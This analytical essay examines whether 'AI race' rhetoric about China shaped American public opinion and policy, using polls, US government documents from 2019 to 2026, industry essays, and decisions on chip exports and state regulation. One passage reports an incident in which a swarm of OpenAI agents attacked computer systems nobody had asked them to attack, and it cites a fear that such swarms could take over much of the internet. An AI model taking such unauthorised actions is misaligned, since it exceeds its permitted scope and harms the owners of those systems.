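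- **Nationalism:** The United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. The text quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risks:** The two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not control, with catastrophic results. The text ended with Elon Musk's remark about World War III.
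- **Common humanity:** This text gave the same warning but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that researchers could still create AI "for the good of the world".

Respondents then reacted to two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table gives the weighted answers from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. The remaining respondents were neutral or did not know.

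| Group (number of people) | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (510) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalism (505) | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks (493) | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity (492) | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist text had no detectable effect. People who had just read that China was on course to win were, if anything, slightly less supportive of military investment than the control group. This is a problem for Allison and Schmidt, who hoped such messages would make Americans more competitive, and also for their critics, who feared they would.

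Only the war-risks text made a statistically significant difference. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that it lowered agreement with military investment "by 27%", but the answers changed less than that figure suggests. Agreement fell by three percentage points and disagreement rose by six. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the average fell from about 0.62 to 0.43. That is roughly a sixth of a standard deviation, or half the effect that teachers' false expectations had on pupils' test scores.

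Even this result is open to doubt. The common-humanity text contained the same warning, word for word, with a different quotation at the end, and it had no such effect. Either Musk's line about a world war produced the whole effect or the result was partly luck. Zhang and Dafoe compared three texts on two statements, which makes six comparisons. If none of the texts had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test of significance.

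A more basic problem is that the control group also read that an arms race was beginning, and both statements mentioned the arms race again. Zhang and Dafoe therefore tested whether a further argument changes the views of people who have just heard that there is a race. The warning was about the effect of hearing about a race at all, which they did not test.

The survey also found, incidentally, that respondents' answers about arming and cooperating were almost unrelated. The overall correlation was −0.05, and even in the war-risks group, where it was strongest, it was only −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. So respondents mostly did not treat arming and cooperating as alternatives, although they had just read about an arms race. Hass and Balin had expected the language of rivalry to crowd out interest in cooperation, but a single exposure did not have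 that effect among ordinary Americans.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked a random half of their respondents to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. Forty-six percent called American research above average or the best in the world, and 53 percent said the same of Chinese research. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many Americans said China was more advanced as said the United States was, though many were unsure. The two surveys' questions are too different to measure a change in opinion. But the idea that China was ahead was already common years before Washington made winning the race its official aim, so official rhetoric can't have created it.

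### Polls that mention China

No experiment published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have mentioned China to some people and not to others, then asked everyone the same question about regulating AI. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a similar one with 2,142 Americans, in which messages about AI's benefits for the environment made people less favourable to regulation and more favourable to subsidies. Framing can therefore change opinions on AI policy, but the study did not test whether mentioning China does.

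In a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 39 percent supported developing AI weapons and 48 percent opposed it, as Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported. If another country were building them, 53 percent would support it. That 14-point rise is far larger than anything Zhang and Dafoe found, and it is what Scharre's argument would predict. Many people seem willing to hold back only if the other side does, like players in a stag hunt.

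But the Gallup question changed the supposed facts, not how they were described. Someone who opposes AI weapons unless a rival is building them can give both answers without being swayed by rhetoric. Race talk would produce the same shift only if it convinced people that the rival was building the weapons.

When polls ask voters to choose between regulating AI and staying ahead in the race, more choose regulation. In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz adds in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found similar results in March 2025, although most voters in that poll also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Jones (2026) reported a similar result in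 *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, from a poll for a coalition of artists' groups, which has an interest in the answer.

Every respondent to the Change Research question heard about the possible downside of losing the lead, so it is impossible to tell how many more would have chosen strict rules without hearing that argument. It may well persuade some people, but evidently not a majority.

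RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans from the same spring. 37 percent gave American leadership in AI the maximum score for importance, and 38 percent gave Chinese leadership the maximum score for concern. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China's. RAND's researchers inferred that the worry reflects people's general view of China and has little to do with AI. If they are right, a politician who invokes the race is mostly appealing to an attitude people already hold. Biggs raised a version of this objection against Merton, arguing that a stated belief may only express an older hostility.

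### From respondents to officials

The respondents were members of the public, not the officials who decide how long to test a weapon or which chips China may buy. Those officials have to consider intelligence reports, superiors and budgets. Hearing the race argument constantly could make them more receptive to it than the respondents are, but their expertise could also make them harder to persuade. A survey of the public cannot show which effect is larger.

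Even the results for the public are hard to interpret, because many of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had presumably met the phrase "AI arms race" before the survey, and people respond less to an argument they already know. The nationalist text may therefore have failed because race language has little effect on opinion, or because it had already had its effect. By 2026 it would be difficult to find a control group of Americans who had never heard of the race.

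Public opinion could still influence governments through politicians' fear of looking weak, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of leaders who gain popularity by responding to a provocation. The Change Research polls suggest that this fear is exaggerated on regulation, but politicians act on what they think voters want. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that the race narrative might rally Republicans and make data centres more acceptable. He also pointed out that, in the war with Iran, voters were largely rejecting a similar trade of higher energy prices for national security.

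The most informative experiment would use officials as subjects. Researchers could give congressional staff a memo on an AI bill, with the references to China removed from half the copies, and ask what they would recommend.

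## Race language in US government documents

Without such an experiment, the best evidence of how officials think about AI is what they have written about it. Between 2019 and 2026, American presidents, agencies and commissions wrote a series of documents that can be compared on what the contest is about, who the rival is, what counts as winning, and what role safety has. These documents are good evidence of whether race framing spread but weaker evidence of what anyone believed, since officials write them partly for voters, companies and foreign governments.

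### From leadership to dominance

Donald Trump signed his first order on AI on 11 February 2019. In it he called continued American leadership "of paramount importance" to economic and national security, and to shaping AI worldwide in keeping with American values. He referred to strategic competitors without naming a country or describing a race. GovLoop, a website for government employees, introduced the order by writing that China was racing to take the lead.

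The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, named China as the rival. In 2021 it warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The commission wanted more federal research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. For the commission, winning meant staying ahead in research, military use and chips all at once.

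Joe Biden's main AI documents gave safety a much larger place. His October 2023 order, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* now lists as defunct, did not mention leadership in its title. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it envisaged promoting safety principles abroad with competitors as well as allies. A year later Biden issued a national security memorandum whose full title, given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, puts advancing American leadership first, using AI for national security second, and fostering safety, security and trustworthiness third. The titles prove little because the two documents had different purposes, but leadership had moved to the front before Trump returned to office.

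Biden's officials were blunter in private. According to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with his senior team "came back to China", and that every move aimed to keep China from getting there first. If so, the government's thinking hardened before its published language did. An administration can apparently act on a belief in a race while saying little about it publicly, and asking officials to tone down their rhetoric would not change that.

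The most literal race language in these documents came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November 2024, its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. The rival was China, and the recommendation did not mention safety.

Trump's *Executive Order 14179* of 23 January 2025 changed the key word to "dominance" by making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The words "China", "race", "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the short text. The only obstacles Trump identified were domestic, namely Biden's policies and "engineered social agendas" in AI systems.

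"Dominance" is a more zero-sum word than "leadership", because several countries can prosper behind a leader but only one can dominate. Trump signed both the 2019 and 2025 orders, so a change of party can't explain the difference in wording, though ChatGPT's release between the two orders and Trump's new advisers could have contributed to it.

Government documents continued to use the word "race" for a while. In the 2025 order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Trump declared that America was "in a race for global technology dominance". He compared the programme it set up to the Manhattan Project, though its purpose was to use AI in scientific research, not to build AGI. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), he wrote that AI leadership would promote "dominance across many domains" and accused Biden of trying to paralyse the industry.

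### The Action Plan

The fullest official statement of race framing is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". Its introduction is signed by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. They began by stating that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, compared this to the space race, which America had won, and called the plan a "roadmap to victory".

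The plan's comparison to the space race doesn't fit its own account of the prize. The space race is remembered as having a finish line, a man on the Moon, and rocket sales had no bearing on who reached it. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem can always grow or shrink, so there is no point at which anyone has won. Pascal and Hwang had complained in 2019 that nobody could say what winning at AI would mean, and the plan defines it as a market position.

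The plan is also vaguer about the rival than its title suggests. The introduction never names China and refers only to competitors and malicious actors. The plan later mentions China in connection with censorship in Chinese models, the rapid expansion of the Chinese electricity grid, and Chinese companies' influence over facial recognition standards. Elsewhere it refers to "adversaries" and "strategic rivals".

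The plan also does not exaggerate China's strength. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the version in AGORA, describes America as the current global leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. It acknowledges that the country is behind on electricity, which is hard to dispute, and on collecting scientific data. The scholars' first prediction was that official language would shift from leadership to winning and would exaggerate the rival. Only the shift to winning happened. Allison and Schmidt had tried to rouse Americans by warning that China was about to overtake them, whereas the 2025 plan says that America is ahead and must stay there.

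The passages on safety are the best evidence against a simple reading of the plan as a charter for recklessness. The plan concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It then proposes several remedies:

- a research programme, under the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on control, and on resistance to deliberate attack
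- federal support for the science of evaluating models, with government and researchers meeting at least twice a year
- tests of the most advanced models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons
- plans for responding when AI systems fail
- compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA by every institution that receives federal research money, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises

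The plan covers most of what Scharre recommended in 2019 and includes a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses. But it has nothing like the talks with China and Russia that he also wanted. Its section on international bodies is about countering Chinese influence in them.

The plan justifies these safety measures as ways to help the United States compete. It says that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, so understanding them would let the country exploit AI more fully. It also says that American models should be tested, partly because they are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Hagendorff expected competitors to treat precautions as impediments, but here officials present some of them as a way to win. This is a real but limited counterexample to his claim. The plan puts more emphasis on removing rules than on any it would keep or add,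 and nearly all its safety measures are tasks for federal agencies. The model tests are to take place "in partnership with" developers, who are under no new obligation.

### What the winner gets

Both parties described AI as a race, but they meant different things by winning. Transformer traces the Biden administration's thinking to three ideas that became popular in Washington after ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If all three are true, almost any delay imposed on China is worthwhile, and withholding advanced chips is the obvious way to impose one.

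Several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea of imminent AGI, which Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The Action Plan never mentions AGI. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", meaning American chips, models, software and standards. On this view, the contest is about diffusion, the spread of AI through economies at home and abroad. In a 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, Trump said that American technologies and standards had to be "adopted worldwide".

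A country racing to build AGI should keep its best chips from its rival, while one that wants everyone to depend on its technology has a reason to sell them. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. The Action Plan draws on both views. It offers the full AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and warns that refusing them would drive them to America's rivals, but it also proposes new controls on parts for chip-making machines and ways of tracking where advanced chips end up.

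US officials used the same phrase to justify both denying sales to China and allowing them, which suggests that race framing does not dictate what governments do. It may still have made some choices easier than others, since either administration would have struggled to defend a policy that conceded the race. But whether an official expected AGI soon would have been a better guide to his China policy than whether he believed in a race.

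Companies supplied much of the language. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules. Transformer also recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, which one official later decided was a sales pitch.

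AI companies disagreed about how to win the race, so the government's race language can't simply be attributed to industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted strict controls on chips for China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, wanted to sell them there. Each presented its preferred policy as the way to win. The companies' commercial motives don't mean they were wrong, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence of what China was doing. Transformer argues that American officials mostly didn't look for it.

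### The texts of 2026

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which by then called itself the Department of War. The strategy repeated his slogan that speed wins and stated the aim of American dominance in military AI. Hegseth also made explicit a trade-off that the Action Plan had avoided, judging that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, in which AI does not reliably do what its users intend.

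This document comes closer than any other to what Scharre feared in 2019, a military that decides it can't wait until its systems are dependable. It is a statement of priorities, though, and doesn't show that any tests were shortened. The judgement that delay is more dangerous than unreliability could even be correct if the alternative really were defeat, but it is worrying because it is applied to systems in general. Whether it is correct surely depends on the system, since unreliability is more dangerous in a program that selects targets than in one that sorts spare parts.

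Official wording did not harden steadily after that. Trump signed an order on AI and cyber defence in June. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the order was meant to protect federal networks and infrastructure and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI innovation", which is close to the language of 2019.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. When a reporter in Ireland asked Trump about it the next day, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said there could be guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and suggested that winning would help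 with the risks.

Trump's remark, made to a reporter at a golf tournament, closely resembles Putin's 2017 line, except that Putin said what the winner would get. It is also a direct example of an official citing the race as his reason for not slowing down, when the heads of three leading developers had said they were willing to. The remark is not enough to establish that he would have decided differently without the race, and he had supported the industry's expansion on economic grounds for years.

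On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only a start, while Sacks treated the matter as settled. The accord bound only American companies. At about the same time Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although his summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress.

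On the same day as the accord, he signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Anyone who repeats CSET's text counts on federal documents will have to search for the new phrase from October 2026 onwards. The order also blurs a distinction on which much of the debate depends. "Superintelligence" used to mean a future system far more capable than people, but in federal usage it now officially covers the software that answers questions about federal services, so an official who speaks of a race to lead in super intelligence could mean either.

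### The case for treating AI as a race

In these documents, officials mostly asserted that there was a race without arguing for it. The arguments appear in essays from the AI industry, and the best of them are more careful than the slogans.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the most widely read argument for an AI race with China, "Situational Awareness", in 2024. He argued that AI would decide the balance of military power, that the Chinese Communist Party would sooner or later realise this, and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. On this view, China's present lack of interest in AGI is not reassuring, because it could change quickly once the technology had proved itself. He wanted a trillion-dollar programme to build computing and power capacity. Transformer notes that he then started a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, which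 invests in companies that would profit from such a programme. The fund shows that he has backed his forecast with money, but it also gives him a financial interest in others believing it.

Amodei proposed a strategy for the same contest that year in "Machines of Loving Grace". A group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to do the same. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining them, and would have stronger armed forces than those that refused. He called this an "entente" and credited the idea to a draft from RAND. Unlike in a plain race, the leader would share the technology afterwards, which Putin also promised. But the strategy requires China to accept a period of military inferiority and trust that the offer will be good, and a government that feared for its survival would have strong reason to try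 to prevent that period from beginning.

By September 2026 Amodei was arguing for slower AI development, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought that even one or two extra years before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

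He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that others could verify its promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where current law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones to the extent that they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

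*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". On this view, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so if American developers lead by a year, they can spend a year on safety. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he added proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted both coordination with China on safety and strict export controls.

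Amodei's version of the case is the strongest anyone has made, because it answers the critics' main objection, that racing would make developers cut corners, by arguing that a lead allows a developer to avoid cutting them. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. At full enmity, where a developer considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, a leader that knows its rivals' capability uses exactly its lead for safety, which is Amodei's rule.

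But the leader's caution in that model also depends on the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half that enmity. This is because a runner-up who can tolerate losing also takes precautions, so the leader can take more without being overtaken. A country can therefore increase safety either by getting further ahead or by making defeat less frightening to both sides. Export controls, and the language used to justify them, may help with the first while making the second harder. Neither Amodei nor his critics have established empirically which effect is larger.

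The political scientist Sarah Kreps has argued that faster progress might be stabilising. That could be true if the dangerous period is when a country is near a decisive lead but does not yet have it, because moving through that period quickly would give a frightened rival less time to attack or sabotage the effort. But it would also leave less time for testing, for negotiation, and for the rival to learn that its fears were mistaken. The argument holds only if the leader gets through this period safely, and Amodei's two reasons for slowing down are reasons to doubt that it would.

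### Kahl's objection

Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defence for policy under Biden, answered the Action Plan in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. His article, *The Myth of the AI Race*, criticised the government for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Kahl did not deny that the United States and China were competing, but he argued that the competition was breaking up into several: over the most advanced models, over computing power, over whose technology and standards the world adopts, and over putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others.

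Kahl put American companies' share of the world's AI computing power at about 70 percent and Chinese companies' share at about 10 percent. The gap in models was much smaller, and the best Chinese systems were already almost as good for everyday work such as translation, summaries or routine code. Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. Kahl expected this to help Chinese firms spread cheaper, slightly less advanced AI around the world and build it into machines, while American firms kept the most advanced services.

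Kahl thought the most likely result was an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country led in different areas and neither won. The United States would then have to prepare for a long competition and deal with China over the risks they shared. This is slightly unfair to the Action Plan, which defined winning by the size of an ecosystem and not by a finish line, but it is a sound criticism of the words "dominance" and "victory". If Kahl is right, no policy could deliver what those words promise, and officials could always say that the race was still on and needed more effort.

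Bauschard, a writer on education and debate, aimed similar questions at Amodei. He accepted that America could not stop while China carried on, but asked what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long. A model's high test score does not produce drones, which also require minerals, factories and trained units. He also cited a warning from the research firm FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt their work before the advantage became permanent. Amodei regards a commanding American lead as a cushion, but Beijing might see it as a sign that it had little time left to act.

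Bauschard also made a weaker criticism, that Amodei feared AI would escape human control yet assumed it would obey the Chinese government. Amodei addresses both possibilities in the passage Bauschard quotes, saying that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems and that, even if they didn't, they could use the systems to dominate democracies.

Kahl and Amodei ultimately disagree about how the technology will develop. Kahl's argument works if AI remains a set of separate capabilities, each needing its own factories, customers and skills. If AI can soon do most of the research that improves AI, a change Amodei thinks has begun, then a lead in models might turn into leads in everything else, and the race would have something like a finish line. The Action Plan uses language that fits Amodei's forecast to promote policies that make most sense if Kahl is right.

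## US decisions in which the race argument was used

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, arms-race rhetoric changes what the government does, which is the second condition for a self-fulfilling prophecy. But lobbyists would mention China even if it made no difference, and officials can cite China to justify things they have already decided to do. Testing her claim therefore requires asking whether particular decisions would have gone differently if nobody had mentioned China.

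### Who promoted the race and what they gained

"When the Chips Are Down" (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, makes the broadest case that the race argument swayed US decisions. One of the four also wrote a long article for Transformer, based largely on the paper. The article relies mostly on public evidence (testimony to Congress, advertisements, company submissions, contract values and other journalists' investigations), but also on interviews with people who study China.

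According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, technology companies began in 2018 to cite competition with China as an argument against regulation. At a Senate hearing that year, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the country "fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes for the hearing, which the paper cites, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

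Defence contractors soon made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale got a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir's contracts are worth up to $10 billion, according to Transformer. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

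The people who talked most about the race often profited from what the government did next. This doesn't show that the talk produced the profits, since the Pentagon may have bought Palantir's software because it worked. The budget figures are also hard to compare. A request for $800 million in 2021 can't cover the same things as the $5 billion that Bloomberg Government estimated for 2020.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is also judging his own forecast, since he co-wrote the Cambridge paper that first warned about race rhetoric. Hashim edits Transformer. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET and RAND, two research groups that helped shape Biden's China policy. To its credit, the article discloses this and counts the funder's network among the promoters of the race story.

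The clearest example of the race argument is OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025, when officials were preparing the AI Action Plan. It opens by describing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and mentions China more than 30 times. Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that the company used the same argument against state AI bills. OpenAI told the government that such bills could weaken the economy and undermine national security, and offered a voluntary partnership with federal agencies instead.

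OpenAI's requests were common. A Just Security round-up of the submissions found that many asked for data centres and energy, federal laws overriding state ones, export controls and clearer copyright rules. The plan promised faster permits for data centres and more government use of AI, and it discouraged state regulation, but it did nothing about copyright. OpenAI had invoked China in every request, so mentioning China can't explain why some succeeded and others failed.

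### Restricting chips, then selling them

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Officials said China would use the chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. When the administration tightened the rules in December 2024, the Commerce Department again gave a military reason in the title of its announcement.

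The 2022 chip rules can be traced to the belief in an AI race. Eric Schmidt's commission had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. Transformer, relying on a Wired investigation, attributes the key work on the rules to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at the commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House.

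A wish to stay ahead of China probably made the 2022 chip export controls broader, although China's military use of chips would be a reason for controls even without a race, and the first Trump administration had already cut off much of the supply to the Chinese company Huawei. Three weeks before the 2022 rules came out, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, as under the old policy, was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. The rules followed this zero-sum reasoning. They also went further than Hass and Balin had recommended in 2019, because Washington at first acted alone, while Hass and Balin had wanted export controls coordinated with allies.

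This is the best evidence that belief in an AI race changed American policy. It is weaker evidence that rhetoric did, because the officials involved had specialized in the subject for years and hardly needed a slogan to persuade them.

Trump's officials continued to describe AI as a race but loosened controls on chip exports. They announced plans to drop Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to much of the world, though IT Brief UK reported that they also planned new controls aimed at China. In April 2025 they stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July they let the sales resume. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how that reversal angered national security experts. In December Trump agreed to sales of a much more powerful chip.

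Nvidia and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended selling chips to China as a way to win the race. The sales also had more ordinary motives, money and trade. New restrictions in 2025 had cost Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in one quarter, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the resumption of H20 chip sales to a deal over Chinese magnets. Trump asked for a share of the revenue, first 15 percent and then 25 percent for a better chip. His willingness to sell on these terms suggests that the government did not think the chips would decide who dominated the world.

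### California and the other states

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have been the first American law to require safety tests of powerful AI models before release. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the campaign seemed to have worked.

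Newsom didn't mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he worried about holding back innovation. He explicitly disagreed with people who said California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. If he had an unstated reason, it more likely concerned California's AI industry than China's. He noted in the message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

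A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Talk of an AI race had become much more prominent by then, and the White House had published "Winning the Race" two months before. That he signed a safety law at that point suggests fear of losing to China had not decided the veto.

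The race argument failed more clearly in Congress. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the arms race to China. Ted Cruz had cited the race that month in arguing against burdening AI developers. Google and OpenAI had asked for federal law to override state laws. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its head said a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance "to surge ahead".

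The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation. Ted Cruz, who had backed the ban, also voted to remove it in the end. Senators had often heard the race argument, but opponents of the ban such as the Republican Marsha Blackburn cared more about state laws that protected children and musicians.

In December 2025 Trump tried to achieve something similar without Congress by signing an order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. That law has little to do with the contest against China, whereas Trump had long objected to what he called "woke" AI.

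New York's governor signed a safety law for advanced models within days of Trump's order. In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed overriding state laws for three years instead of ten. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about advanced AI. By then the White House was less strict about state laws than its order suggested. Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI permission to seek state regulation. That would be odd if officials believed state rules would let China win the race, and is easier to explain if they mainly objected to rules that friendly companies disliked.

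### Undoing Biden's order

Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The White House said three days later that the order's "onerous" requirements would have threatened American technological leadership. On 27 January, David Sacks wrote that the success of R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that Trump had been right to repeal the order, because Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

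Trump had already decided to repeal Biden's AI order when Sacks made his argument, so the argument cannot have caused the repeal. Trump would almost certainly have repealed the order even if DeepSeek had never existed. He had promised to do so during his campaign, and the Republican platform of July 2024 condemned the order for hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. On the day he repealed it, he also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders. Sacks's argument was also misleading, because China had had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments of public services.

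### The order that Trump wouldn't sign

The May 2026 case is much harder to dismiss. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would share it only with selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. The White House then drafted an order under which developers could choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. The draft stated that it created no compulsory licence. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order.

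Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on Trump's AI order, and officials believed he supported it. The night before the signing, he began to worry that a later administration could make the voluntary review compulsory. On the morning of 21 May, he called Trump and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) attributes this account to Politico and other media.

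Trump called off an order to rein in AI while some of the executives invited to the ceremony were still on their way to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead. Two days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had said that Trump wanted to "win the AI race against all other countries in the world" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

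An adviser used the race argument against Trump's AI executive order, and Trump delayed the order the same day and gave the race as his reason. The evidence for the other decisions is much less direct, but even this one has several competing explanations. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks feared compulsory licensing, which would have been a concern even if China had no AI industry. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were still fighting over who would test the models, and people in the industry wondered why the Treasury had a leading role.

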